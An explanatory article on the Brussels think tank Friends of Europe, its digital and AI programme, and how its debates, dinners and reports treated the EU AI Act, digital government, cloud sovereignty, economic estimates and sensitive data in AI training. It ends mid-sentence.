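# Friends of Europe's digital and AI programme and its debates on the EU AI Act

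## What Friends of Europe is and how its debates on AI work

Friends of Europe is a think tank in Brussels. It publishes reports and opinion articles, but most of its work is organising discussions among European Commission officials, members of the European Parliament, national ministers, company executives and civil society groups. It covers digital policy, and has held a number of debates on artificial intelligence and on the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

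According to its *Membership* page, Friends of Europe connects policymakers with the citizens, businesses and civil society affected by their decisions, whereas most think tanks see themselves as a bridge between academia and policymaking. Because Friends of Europe convenes debates, it produces lists of speakers and questions more often than findings of its own.

Giles Merritt, a former Brussels correspondent of the *Financial Times*, and Geert Cami, who ran the conference company Forum Europe for more than a decade, founded Friends of Europe in 1999. On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Friends of Europe*, gives the same names and year. Companyweb's business listing, *Friends Of Europe (ASBL)*, dates the Belgian non-profit association to 15 January 1999 and puts its staff at 25.5 full-time equivalents in 2024, down from 35.7 in 2022. Étienne Davignon, a Belgian minister of state, was its president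 for many years and signed its *Annual report 2021* (2023) in that role. He died on 18 May 2026 (Jacques Delors Institute, 2026).

Isabelle Durant, a former deputy prime minister of Belgium and former vice-president of the European Parliament, is now Friends of Europe's president. Cami is secretary general of both Friends of Europe and a newer body above it, the Jacques Delors Friends of Europe Foundation. The Foundation joins Friends of Europe with the Jacques Delors Institutes in Paris, Berlin and Brussels, three think tanks named after the former Commission president. Friends of Europe (2025) announced the Foundation in July 2025, and it officially launched on 16 October at that year's State of Europe roundtable.

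Dharmendra Kanani, Friends of Europe's director of policy and programmes and chief spokesperson, moderates most of the AI debates. He joined from the European Foundation Centre and had earlier run the England operations of the Big Lottery Fund, a large British grant-maker. Friends of Europe's *Our Team & Governance* page lists two other people with a direct role in this work. Kaoru Inoue leads the digital and space programme, and Valeriya Ionan, Ukraine's deputy minister for digital transformation from 2019 to 2025, is senior fellow for "Peace, AI and Defence, and Digital Governance".

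Friends of Europe has no programme devoted solely to AI. The site menu on its page for *The Festival of Politics and Ideas* (2026) lists fourteen programmes and initiatives, and AI belongs mainly to Digital & Data Governance. Some of the organisation's work on AI falls outside that programme. It filed a 2025 dinner on AI in healthcare under Sustainable Livelihoods, and Debating Europe, its platform for citizens, made a podcast series on AI and democracy.

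### What the digital programme set out to do

Friends of Europe describes the programme's aims most clearly in the 2024 statement on its *Digital & Data Governance* page. The statement, from a European election year, begins with plans to discuss how technology, "in particular AI", affects democracy and inclusion, and how generative AI is changing the relationship between citizens and governments, especially as public services go online. It then says that people in every member state should gain the skills to use digital public services and take part in civic life. The year's plan also covered health data, fast internet connections, virtual worlds and space policy.

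Friends of Europe's one real argument in the statement is that digital tools can strengthen democracy, but the risks are just as large if the EU "relies solely on regulating tech companies" and does not also prepare its citizens for democracy and work in the age of AI. Its examples of regulation were the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest platforms' market power. It called both laws considerable leaps, so its objection is to relying on regulation alone.

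The statement does not mention the AI Act, although Parliament adopted the law in March 2024. Friends of Europe asked what balance the EU should strike between regulation and innovation, but did not answer the question.

Friends of Europe's *2024 Annual report* (2026) describes a year of work on AI in elections and democracy, the future of work and transatlantic relations, including a first AI & Society Forum in September 2024. A second stream treated digital leadership as part of Europe's competitiveness. For 2025, the organisation announced that it would concentrate on "the positive applications of AI", and named conflict response and public information related to Ukraine, sustainability, education and health.

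Friends of Europe's emphasis has shifted from AI's possible effects on democracy towards the possible benefits of AI. The size of the shift is hard to judge because the 2024 statement already mentioned opportunities and the plan for 2025 is a short paragraph. Friends of Europe doesn't take a position in either text on what the AI Act should require.

### From the invitation to the published output

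The debates follow a common pattern. Friends of Europe, often with a partner that helps to pay, chooses a topic and invites or admits an audience. On the event page, it publishes a few paragraphs on why the subject matters, usually with a short list of questions to discuss. The page stays online after the debate, sometimes with a summary added and sometimes with little changed except the verb tenses.

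Often all that remains of a debate is the framing text and the questions, which are unsigned. Friends of Europe states that its contracts with partners guarantee its editorial independence and leave the balance of events and reports to it alone. On that basis, the framing text expresses the organisation's own view, even where a partner helped choose the subject. It is not evidence of what any participant thought.

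"What the Chief Says" is the most closed format, a series of informal, off-the-record conversations between a senior decision-maker and Friends of Europe's fee-paying members. According to the *What the Chief Says* page, the 60-minute conversation on the AI Act took place online when the EU was "set to pass" the law. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs who steered the Act through the European Parliament, spoke for ten minutes, and Friends of Europe's members then commented and asked questions.

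The page gives the topic, the guest and the questions that framed the debate, such as what the law would mean for innovation in Europe and whether it would be enough to ensure ethical use. It does not record Tudorache's answers. His biography on the page lists him as diplomatic adviser to a Commission vice-president, a post he took up later.

The policymakers' dinner admits a wider mix of people, though still by invitation. Friends of Europe's *Clearing the skies*, the page for a dinner on drones, describes the format as one for senior people from the private sector, the public sector and civil society. Some dinners take place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot trace an argument to its source. The rule is looser than "off the record", which usually means the content stays private too.

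One example of the format is the healthcare dinner, which Friends of Europe convened with four other organisations, including the World Economic Forum and HealthAI, a non-profit that helps countries regulate AI in health (*Turning regulation into leadership*, Friends of Europe, 2025). Roche and Philips supported the event. The hosts decided in advance that the central question would be how Europe could use the period in which the AI Act takes effect to achieve both "regulatory excellence and market leadership" in healthcare AI by 2027. Three narrower questions followed, on cooperation across borders, on joint work between policymakers, doctors, patients and industry, and on setting a global standard. The page cites the Chatham House Rule and also lists discussants, including a director from the Commission's health department, a member of the European Parliament and a policy director at Roche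 Diagnostics.

The central question assumes that strict rules and commercial success go together. Guests may have disputed this, but the page has no account of the discussion. It still describes the dinner in the future tense and promises "insights in forging a roadmap". The Chatham House Rule does not explain the omission, since it allows the organisers to publish a summary without names.

For other dinners, even the terms of the conversation are unclear. Friends of Europe's page for *High quality data and high quality rights*, a debate on personal data in AI training, advertises a "frank conversation" but does not mention the Rule. (The text calls the event a dinner and the schedule calls it a lunch.) The page for *Embracing digital government for Europe's citizens* has a section headed "What happened?", which makes the case for AI in public administration and describes in one sentence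 the kinds of people who came. The page also lists five set questions and names two speakers, but it doesn't report anything either of them said. The text under "What happened?" is framing, and it would be an easy mistake to quote it as the outcome of the dinner.

Public forums are easier to use as evidence because viewers can attribute remarks to the people who made them. Friends of Europe held its Festival of Politics and Ideas on 1 October 2026, for example, in person and as a livestream. The views expressed at such events are the speakers' own, though the organisers influence the discussion through whom they invite and what they ask. The annual report gives only the month and general themes of the AI & Society Forum, held in September 2024, and does not describe the speeches.

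Friends of Europe also runs a yearly summit with a corporate partner, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian information technology company. The partnership began with a summit in December 2024. Friends of Europe's *Prepare, Provide, Pioneer* (2025) documents the next one, held on 18 November 2025. Its livestreamed programme covered digital security, public services, business and the regulation of AI around the world, and most sessions had their own framing text and set questions. Kanani led two of the sessions and, in the evening, an invitation-only policymakers' dinner on investment in innovation.

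The published summary of this event does name speakers. Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister, stressed democratic control over new technologies as a protection against dependence on large American and Chinese companies. Enrico Letta, the former Italian prime minister, spoke about completing the EU's single market by 2028. He is president of the Jacques Delors Institute, which belongs to the same Foundation as Friends of Europe. Daumantas Dvilinskas, who heads the payments company TransferGo, spoke about electing leaders who understand digital questions. The organiser paraphrased these remarks, and the summary covers only these three of the roughly twenty people on the day's programme. It includes nothing from the dinner.

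Reports are Friends of Europe's most durable output, but also its rarest. In 2024 it held 76 events (50 in person, 20 online and 6 hybrid) and issued 11 publications, including event reports and three studies, so most events cannot have had their own report.

The texts also differ in whose views they represent. *10 Policy Choices for a Renewed Social Contract for Europe*, launched at the European Parliament in February 2024, contains recommendations that Friends of Europe promotes as its own. Event reports recount discussions, and when they credit a point to "participants", readers cannot tell whether one guest held the view or all of them did. Friends of Europe also published 100 articles by 80 authors in its #CriticalThinking series in 2024, each expressing the views of whoever signed it.

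### The AI Act and its current timetable

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, including social scoring and AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, as the European Parliament's *Digital agenda for Europe* summarises. High-risk systems are those used in areas the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or education, or as safety parts of regulated products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, check data quality, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Lighter transparency duties cover chatbots and synthetic media, and most other systems face few new obligations.

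Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and be built into many products, have separate duties. They must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package to simplify EU digital law, changed the timetable. The package also covers data protection, including sensitive data in AI training. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties start once technical standards were ready, or by fixed dates at the latest. The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, sets fixed dates instead. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*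 (2026), six days before the old deadline for many high-risk systems. The new dates below come from *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining provisions |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
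| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed sensitive areas |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

Older event pages still give the previous dates. The page for the healthcare dinner refers to milestones in August 2027, but that deadline is now August 2028 for AI built into medical devices.

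## Debates on the EU AI Act from drafting to implementation

Friends of Europe was debating the AI Act before the EU had settled any of these dates. The wording of its invitation to an online call with Dragoș Tudorache suggests that the call took place before the European Parliament adopted the law in March 2024. The invitation does not mention the political deal that the EU institutions reached in December 2023, so the call could have come before or after it.

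In the call, titled "cracking the code or curbing competitiveness?", Friends of Europe wrote that the EU was ahead of the United States in making rules for AI but "still playing catchup to reality". It asked members to consider how the law would affect innovation, what businesses that rely on AI stood to gain or lose, and whether the Act would be enough or was only "the first of many checks and balances to come".

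One of the main disputes late in the negotiations was over foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, which the final Act covers as general-purpose AI models. DIGITALEUROPE, an association of technology companies, responded to the deal on 8 December 2023 with *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* Its director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, argued that the Act should regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that a "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had overturned this approach. Regulating these models was not a new idea to Tudorache, because the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 already contained duties for them. Members may well have asked him about it, but the subject is not in the invitation.

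Friends of Europe's *As an AI lawmaker, Europe could recover its global lost ground* (2023) argued that the Act could give the EU influence abroad. It said the EU has more credibility as a regulator than the United States, which tends to be lax with big business, or China, whose rules other countries are unlikely to accept. It gave the maximum fine as €40 million or 7% of a company's global turnover, which was the figure in the draft; the final Act has €35 million or 7%. The argument only works if other governments want to follow the EU's example, and two years later Friends of Europe was openly asking whether they would.

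### The AI & Society forum of September 2024

The forum on 26 September 2024, less than two months after the Act entered into force, is the best documented of these debates. Friends of Europe held it in person and livestreamed it. The summary in the organisation's *AI & Society 2024* (2024) includes at least one remark from each of the nine speakers. Dharmendra Kanani moderated both sessions, the first on work and the second on democracy.

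Friends of Europe built its session on work around the problem that Europe was adopting AI too slowly. It cited the EU's 2024 Digital Decade report, according to which companies' use of AI and the number of technology specialists were falling short of the 2030 targets. The questions set for the session were about raising productivity without harming job security, closing skills gaps and helping employers retrain their staff. None mentioned the AI Act, although hiring is one of the areas the Act classes as high-risk.

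Jens-Henrik Jeppesen, speaking for Workday, which sells software for hiring and managing staff, said that companies have a responsibility to base their innovation on ethical principles. His remark leaves open whether companies should decide for themselves what those principles require or whether a regulator should check, a question that matters for a company selling hiring software.

Abigail Gilbert, co-director of the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, called for "an experimental approach to governance, a collaborative architecture". She said this kind of coordinated regulation had already begun in the UK, which has no equivalent of the AI Act. Her suggestion fits awkwardly with a law that sets detailed duties years in advance, but the Act does allow some experimentation by requiring member states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test AI systems under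 a regulator's supervision.

Friends of Europe also reported that participants heard that "more stringent regulation" was needed to protect the trust, autonomy and dignity of people who work with AI. This is the clearest demand for stricter AI rules in the published material on the four events. Friends of Europe did not attribute it to anyone, so it could be the view of one panellist or several.

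In its framing text for the democracy session, Friends of Europe described the EU and the United States as partners committed to protecting elections, and asked how the 2024 elections on both sides of the Atlantic might change the development and enforcement of AI rules. Paul Nemitz, a senior adviser in the Commission's justice department who had led its work on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), called the AI Act "the first generation of trying to apply democracy to technology". In other words, elected lawmakers should set the terms on which companies develop AI, and the Act is an early attempt that later laws will presumably revise.

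Max Reddel, who directs work on advanced AI at the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank, wanted the public involved more directly, saying that people "need to be in the room where AI decisions are made, in real-time". Companies make many of the important decisions while developing a system, so passing a law through Parliament would not achieve that. His published remarks don't cover who would represent the public or what power those representatives would have.

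Friends of Europe wrote in its summary that Gilbert "agreed" with Reddel, but the two spoke in different sessions. The organisers arranged the remarks by theme, so the two may have commented independently.

Lindsay Gorman and Sam Jeffers shared a panel and disagreed about how much AI threatens elections. Gorman, who runs the technology programme at the German Marshall Fund of the United States, warned that "even a cheap fake puts doubt in your mind" and that people can no longer trust their own eyes and ears. Jeffers, who runs Who Targets Me, which makes software that shows how political campaigns use paid advertising, replied that people who stoke fears of AI should reconsider how they think elections and democracy work. He considered it more useful to study how people receive and believe information than to blame AI for electoral trends.

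Both could be right, because they were describing different effects. Jeffers doubted that AI explains how people vote. Gorman was concerned that fakes make voters doubt genuine recordings too, which can happen even if no fake changes anyone's vote. Evidence that fakes rarely swing elections would support Jeffers without refuting Gorman. Her claim would need evidence that AI itself is reducing trust, and she weakened it slightly by adding that AI had arrived in an already "very precarious environment". Neither cited a study in the published remarks.

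The Act deals with fakes mainly by requiring providers to mark synthetic content, which addresses Gorman's problem more than Jeffers's. Even there, marking helps only when the provider complies, so an unmarked video could still be genuine or fake.

### The summit of November 2025

Friends of Europe no longer mentioned a transatlantic partnership on AI rules in its framing text for the TEPS European Policy Summit, which it ran with Tata Consultancy Services on 18 November 2025. In the introduction to the session "AI without borders", it described the United States as "rolling back federal regulation" and leaving rules to the individual states. It described China as deploying AI quickly in public services while calling for a new global regulatory body, and India and Singapore as developing oversight sector by sector. It presented the AI Act as a risk-based framework that promotes ethics, transparency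 and accountability, "though some warn it may dampen innovation".

Friends of Europe sorted these approaches into three models: rule-based in the EU, market-driven in the United States and state-coordinated in Asia. The last model fits its examples poorly, since sector-by-sector oversight in India and Singapore has little in common with China's state-driven deployment. Friends of Europe then asked whether the world was heading towards common rules or fragmentation, what regions could learn from one another, and where rules should reflect local values.

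The panel included Yolanda Díaz, Spain's labour minister; Juha Heikkilä, who manages the Commission's international relations on AI; Billy Jörgensen of AI Sweden; Veronica Ștefan of Digital Citizens Romania; and Abhishek Singh, who heads India's national AI programme. Nobody represented the United States or China, so two of the three main approaches to AI had no one to defend them.

The published summary includes remarks from only one of the five panellists, Díaz. According to Friends of Europe, she argued for democratic control of technology because large American and Chinese companies may have accountability structures that do not match European standards. This argument would hold even if the AI Act worked perfectly. Heikkilä's remarks would have been especially useful, because he previously led the Commission unit that developed the EU's AI strategy and now deals with the governments whose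 rules the panel was comparing. Friends of Europe livestreamed the sessions, but the event page lists neither a report nor a recording.

Other sessions considered regulation in terms of business and security. Panellists in the opening session had to consider how the EU could "de-risk AI and digital infrastructure without stifling competitiveness". They included Mathieu Michel, who worked on the AI Act as Belgium's secretary of state for digitisation. In a later session for executives, Friends of Europe asked what industry should demand from regulators and what responsibility technology leaders have for the public good. The next day, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay the high-risk duties.

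### The healthcare dinner and the report that followed

The policymakers' dinner on healthcare AI took place in the last three months of 2025. Friends of Europe wrote in the invitation that the dinner would build on a panel at the European Health Forum Gastein, an annual health policy conference in Austria. HealthAI, one of the dinner's hosts, organised that panel, which met on 1 October 2025, according to European Health Forum Gastein's *Harnessing AI for health and economic competitiveness* (2025).

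The discussants included Marco Marsella, responsible for digital health at the Commission; András Kulja, a surgeon and member of the European Parliament; Afua van Haasteren of Roche Diagnostics; and Ricardo Baptista Leite, HealthAI's chief executive. The problem for discussion was that a company selling an AI diagnostic tool in Europe may have to comply with the AI Act, the rules on medical devices, the GDPR and the rules for the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records. Friends of Europe counted these rules among the strengths of "one of the world's most advanced governance models", but added that Europe must show how they work together.

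The event had an outcome that isn't listed on its page. In May 2026 HealthAI published *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness*, a report subtitled "Translating the EU AI Act into Action". In the acknowledgements, HealthAI thanks Friends of Europe for its support and for meetings held for the report. Slides for the report list a "Friends of Europe Chatham House Roundtable 2025" among the sources, which is almost certainly the dinner. HealthAI also drew on the Gastein panel, off-the-record consultations with 20 people and a review of documents published up to April 2026.

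Several of the recommendations match the dinner's questions. HealthAI's *Turning the EU AI Act into action for health across Europe* proposes clarifying how the AI Act, the health data rules and the medical device rules relate to one another, and setting up channels for member states to learn from each other. HealthAI also wants stakeholders, including patients, doctors and the manufacturers that regulators supervise, to be involved in decisions on oversight structures, enforcement priorities and conformity assessment (the procedure for checking that a product meets the legal requirements). Roche and Philips, which both make medical technology, paid for the report.

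Outsiders cannot tell which of these ideas came from the dinner. The organisers chose the questions beforehand, and guests may have repeated positions that HealthAI heard elsewhere. Still, this is the only one of the four debates with a traceable link to published recommendations.

### Which parts of the Act the debates covered

Most of the discussion concerned subjects that the Act treats as high-risk, though Friends of Europe seldom used the term. Hiring software came up indirectly at the 2024 forum, and medical AI was the subject of the dinner. The forum's session on elections also touched on the high-risk category, which includes systems intended to influence how people vote. Transparency appears in the Tudorache invitation and in the summit's description of the Act. The Act's bans do not appear in the published material on any of the four events.

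General-purpose AI models and the extra duties for the most capable ones, which are aimed at risks such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control, don't appear there either. Friends of Europe came closest at the summit, where it named deepfakes and autonomous cyberattacks as new challenges, but it presented them as a problem for Europe's cyber defences and did not connect them to the duties of model developers. Reddel works on advanced AI, but his published remarks were about public participation.

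At its State of Europe festival on 1 October 2026, Friends of Europe held a session called "Preparing for transformative AI". Transformative AI usually means AI that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The speakers were Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI; Cristina Caffarra, who chairs EuroStack, a campaign for European-made technology; Fritzi Köhler-Geib of the German central bank; and Philippe Notton, whose company SiPearl designs processors for supercomputers. Friends of Europe asked them whether Europe should build its own frontier AI "at all costs", secure access to foreign systems or do both. It also asked what investment and computing capacity this would require and how public institutions could keep citizens' interests at the centre.

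Later the same day, Friends of Europe held an invitation-only roundtable on the geopolitics of AI in partnership with the School of Moral Ambition, which encourages professionals to work on pressing global problems. In its introduction, Friends of Europe argued that Europe could gain leverage by expanding its domestic computing capacity and forming a coalition of "like-minded middle powers". It said Europe should use that leverage partly to shape "the international governance and safety of artificial intelligence". This is the most direct reference to AI safety in its event programme, but the three discussion questions covered only Europe's sources of leverage, computing capacity and the coalition.

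By 2026 the programme therefore covered advanced AI, but mainly as something Europe lacks. None of the six questions for the two sessions concerned the Act's duties for general-purpose models, which had applied for almost 14 months, or the severe harm such models might cause. Another policymakers' debate, *AI and energy grids in Europe*, was also about the conditions for building AI, in this case connecting data centres to the electricity network.

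### How the questions changed

The framing texts show a move from judging the Act to applying it. Before adoption, Friends of Europe asked what the law would do to business and whether it would be enough. By late 2025, in its invitation to the healthcare dinner, the organisation took the law as given and asked how to "leverage" its implementation. Much of this change would have happened anyway, because there is little purpose in debating whether to pass a law once it is in force.

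After the Tudorache call, the set questions for these events no longer covered whether the Act's protections go far enough, even though the forum's own summary recorded a call for stricter rules. This change is more noticeable than any shift towards applying the Act at the lowest cost. Competitiveness was already in the title of the Tudorache call, and the dinner's hosts wanted the rules to give European companies an advantage, which is more ambitious than keeping costs down. The sample is small, and a dinner on medical technology would naturally have different questions from a members' call on the whole law.

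Friends of Europe's focus shifted along with the wider debate in Brussels. In December 2024 the Centre for European Reform, another think tank, called the implementation of the AI Act the first big test of the Commission's promise to cut red tape. By mid-2026 EU leaders were planning their first meeting devoted to AI, and Semafor's *EU leaders to discuss AI later this year* cited Politico's view that AI had become a matter of "national security and geopolitical influence" as well as regulation. In its text for that October's State of Europe session, Friends of Europe wrote that preparing for transformative AI "will require more than regulating AI".

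## Debates and reports on AI in government, cloud services and data

Friends of Europe was asking what Europe needs besides regulation several years before AI became prominent in its programme. An early example is *Connected Europe*, its report on a study that ran for a year across Europe with support from the telecoms company Vodafone. IEU Monitoring, a news service on EU affairs, covered the launch at Friends of Europe's flagship conference. The day's debates included the recovery from COVID-19 and the fate of Afghan women after the Taliban takeover, which suggests that the launch was in autumn 2021.

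Friends of Europe drew four "insights" from the study: the green and digital transitions must become one, no one should be left behind, data must create value for both industry and society, and people must be able to trust digital tools. It recommended that Europe build a digital brand, so that "Made in Europe" stands for fairness, quality and sustainability at an affordable price. Friends of Europe's *Listening to different European voices is key for the green digital transition*, an article from the same project, also calls for investment in digital infrastructure and for regulation that supports it.

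The people consulted wanted European technology to offer strict privacy and data protection, according to early feedback in The Parliament Magazine. Many also said they would give up some privacy for convenience and lower cost, as long as quality improved. These wishes are hard to combine, and policymakers would still have to decide which data people may trade away and who checks that they get something in return. Friends of Europe doesn't state in its online summary how many people took part or how it chose them, so it is hard to tell how widely Europeans share these views.

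### The dinner on AI in government

By 2025 Friends of Europe's work on AI reflected the same interest in public services and trust. Its dinner "Embracing digital government for Europe's citizens" is one of the few that led to a published report. The report's page headers date the dinner to 5 May 2025, but the cover has the numbers "20 05", which could mean 20 May. The Chatham House Rule applied, so Friends of Europe attributed most points to unnamed "participants".

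The report recommends that governments train public employees to use AI, coordinate across Europe and share infrastructure, and replace old IT systems that AI tools cannot work with. It also recommends that they improve the market for cloud services and data through enforceable standards, security, openness and more flexibility for users, and make sure that AI in public services is transparent, safe, ethical and designed around citizens.

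The examples of what AI can do for government are weak. One is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. It is a specialised scientific tool, so its success is poor evidence that a language model can help an office process building permits.

A better example is Albert, which drafts replies to the public for French civil servants to correct. Implement Consulting Group's *The AI opportunity for eGovernment in the EU* (2025), a study discussed at the dinner, reports that response times fell from seven days to three in a pilot with 1,000 participants. The consultancy also describes a chatbot at the Swedish tax agency that handles about 500,000 conversations a year, roughly half outside opening hours. It cautions that other initiatives supported most of these projects, so AI may not explain all the improvement.

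A "recurring message" at the dinner was that policymakers should move away from a mindset "focused solely on regulatory containment" and actively support growth. Friends of Europe reported a consensus that governments should implement the AI Act consistently, without adding burdens that might deter public-sector innovation.

In public services, however, rules that burden the administration often protect the people whose cases it decides. The Act classes AI that helps decide who receives public benefits as high-risk, and public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system. Friends of Europe included public trust among the recommendations but did not discuss any case in which protecting that trust would slow the adoption of AI.

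Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who helped steer the Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act through Parliament, later disputed that regulation was the main obstacle. He told a conference in Dublin that Europe's problems are "about compute, capital and energy" (Bracy, 2026, *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*). He put Europe's share of global computing capacity at roughly 5%. If he is right, lighter rules alone would do little for growth.

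### What digital sovereignty requires

Europe's shortage of computing capacity is also one reason its governments rely on foreign cloud providers. In the dinner report, Friends of Europe defined digital sovereignty as the ability of governments and institutions to keep control of data and infrastructure. Besides considering where a provider stores data, participants wanted customers to be able to switch providers, use several clouds together and keep local control of encryption and oversight.

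A company from outside Europe can meet all of these conditions by building data centres in the EU, letting a government hold its own encryption keys and making its software compatible with competitors' services. None of the conditions concerns who owns the provider or which country's laws it must obey. Participants welcomed "sovereign cloud" services that combine European privacy standards with the scale of global platforms, and Implement Consulting Group cited Google Cloud as an example.

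Google had a commercial interest in this definition, because its cloud business is smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's and easier switching could win it customers. The two speakers Friends of Europe listed for the dinner were Karen Massin, Google's head of EU government affairs, and Martin Thelle, lead author of the consultancy's studies.

Switching cloud providers is still difficult. In a survey the consultancy cites, six in ten public-sector organisations that had considered it said existing licensing terms were a key reason for staying.

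The first argument for a stricter definition is that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities order a company under US jurisdiction to hand over data it stores in Europe. Encryption protects this data if only the customer has the keys, but most AI services need to decrypt data to process it.

A foreign government could also order a provider to stop serving a customer, and holding the keys would not keep the service running. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, said in 2026 that Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that hospitals and energy grids need. Yolanda Díaz's concern about the accountability of American and Chinese companies also supports a definition that considers who controls the provider.

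A stricter definition would leave governments with fewer suppliers, probably at higher prices, and could cut them off from some of the best AI models. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, proposed a compromise in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. The EU would develop its own sovereign cloud industry, and European providers would have access to the latest American technology under common security rules.

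The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act also takes a middle position. According to Bracy, it would create a single EU framework for assessing the sovereignty of cloud and AI services but keep "most of our market open to like-minded partners". Much will depend on which public services fall into the closed part of the market.

### Where the economic figures come from

The dinner report supports its call for faster adoption with estimates that generative AI could contribute €1.2–1.4 trillion to EU GDP "over the next decade", that a five-year delay could reduce this to €0.3–0.4 trillion, and that public administrations could gain €100 billion a year.

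All three come from studies that Google commissioned. The GDP estimate first appeared in Implement Consulting Group's *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024). The study on digital government repeated it and added the figure for public administration. The consultancy states in both studies that Google does not endorse the estimates. It also states that it relied on information from Google without independently verifying it.

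Implement Consulting Group used a method that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published in 2023. The firm used a US database of occupations to estimate how far generative AI could automate 39 kinds of work activity, such as getting information. It assumed that AI could not automate anything above level 4 on the database's seven-point scale of difficulty. It then calculated the share of work that AI could do in about 900 occupations and matched these occupations to European jobs.

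The method sorts jobs into three groups by that share. A job below 10% counts as unaffected, and about 32% of EU jobs are in this group. From 10% to 49%, AI complements the worker, which applies to about 61% of EU jobs. At 50% or more, AI may partly or fully replace the worker, which applies to about 7%.

Workers who use AI as a complement would become more productive, adding €1–1.1 trillion. Workers whose time AI frees up would add another €300–350 billion in new jobs, minus €50–100 billion because some of those jobs would be less productive. The total would be €1.2–1.4 trillion, or about 8% of EU GDP.

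The €1.2–1.4 trillion is a yearly amount, reached after about ten years of widespread adoption. The consultancy's one-page summary of the study labels it "annual impact". The phrase "over the next decade" in the dinner report makes it look like a ten-year total, which would average only €120–140 billion a year, less than 1% of GDP.

To produce its warning about delay, the consultancy moved its adoption curve back by five years and measured the gain at the same date as before. In the delayed scenario, Europe gains 2% of GDP instead of 8% by that date, but it would still reach 8% five years later. It would lose a great deal of income in the meantime, but it would not permanently lose three quarters of the gain. The consultancy assumed the five-year delay and did not estimate how much delay, if any, the AI Act would cause.

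If a five-year delay leaves Europe with a 2% gain in GDP after ten years, the main scenario must reach about 2% after five. *AI and Productivity in Europe* (2025), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated a total productivity gain of about 1% over five years. The Google-commissioned estimate measures GDP rather than productivity, but it appears to be about twice as high over the same period, a much smaller gap than comparing 8% with 1% suggests.

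The IMF economists also gave some support to the concern about regulation raised at the dinner. They calculated that national and EU rules could reduce the gain by more than 30% if those rules halved AI's potential in the work they affect. The halving is also an assumption, not a measured effect.

In *How Europe can embrace the generative AI opportunity*, PwC's consultancy Strategy& expected generative AI to add 0.4% to 0.7% to GDP growth in continental Europe by 2030.

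The estimate of 8% could be too low, because AI systems have become much more capable since the method's limit on difficult tasks was set in 2023. It could also be too high, because Implement Consulting Group assumed that total employment would not change. The group calculated that the gain would fall to 5% if workers did not move successfully into new jobs. It also warned that part of the gain may already be included in existing forecasts, which assume some growth from new technology.

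The €100 billion for public administration is the estimated value of higher productivity, not a budget saving. Implement Consulting Group estimated that AI could make public administration 10% more productive. Governments do not sell most of their services, so national accounts value them at what they cost to provide, and the group valued the gain at about 10% of that cost.

Participants at the dinner argued that these gains could help governments pay for the green transition and security. But an office that handles 10% more applications with the same staff has no extra money to spend. The government would have to cut the office's costs or move staff to other work. The consultancy attributed 40% of the gain to better and faster services, which would benefit citizens without freeing up money. It estimated that low-risk uses, which it recommended starting with, would provide only 15–20% of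 the gain, or €15–20 billion a year.

### Special category data in AI training

Friends of Europe's debate on special category data, "High quality data and high quality rights", was about the information that AI developers need. The event page has no date or report of the discussion, but it covers the Digital Omnibus, so the debate took place after November 2025, probably in 2026.

Friends of Europe argued that AI models need large and varied datasets to diagnose illness accurately in different populations and to translate Europe's many languages. The listed guest speakers were Aleksandra Appelfeld of Philips and Andrea Tassistro of Owkin, which uses AI to discover drugs. Both companies have an interest in health data. Friends of Europe wrote that regulators and civil society representatives also attended, but it did not name any.

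Sensitive data usually enters training sets by accident. Developers copy large amounts of text and images from the public internet, including posts about illnesses, political arguments and photographs of faces. Filters can remove some of the sensitive data, but a post about attending a particular place of worship can reveal someone's religion without any word a filter would catch. SealMetrics' *AI Act amendments* explains that developers cannot guarantee a large dataset contains no sensitive data.

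This creates a legal problem under the GDPR, which requires a company to have a legal basis for using any personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the person's rights do not override. To use special category data, the company must also qualify for one of a short list of exceptions to a general ban.

The Commission proposed a change to each requirement. A new Article 88c would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. A new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would cover special category data that remains in a training set despite the developer's efforts to keep it out. Developers would have to take technical measures to avoid collecting such data and to use as little of it as possible when selecting sources, training and testing. They would also have to remove or protect any they find.

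The exception covers only leftover data, so it would not solve one of the problems that Friends of Europe raised. A company that wants its diagnostic tool to work equally well for different ethnic groups may need to collect health and ethnicity data deliberately, which would require another exception, such as explicit consent. The separate AI Act changes, which are now law, deal with one kind of deliberate use, detecting and correcting bias. During the negotiations on those changes, the Council, which represents the member states, restored a rule that developers may use special category data for this purpose only where strictly necessary, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*.

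Friends of Europe also asked whether privacy-enhancing technologies could help Europe set a global standard. Several kinds exist:

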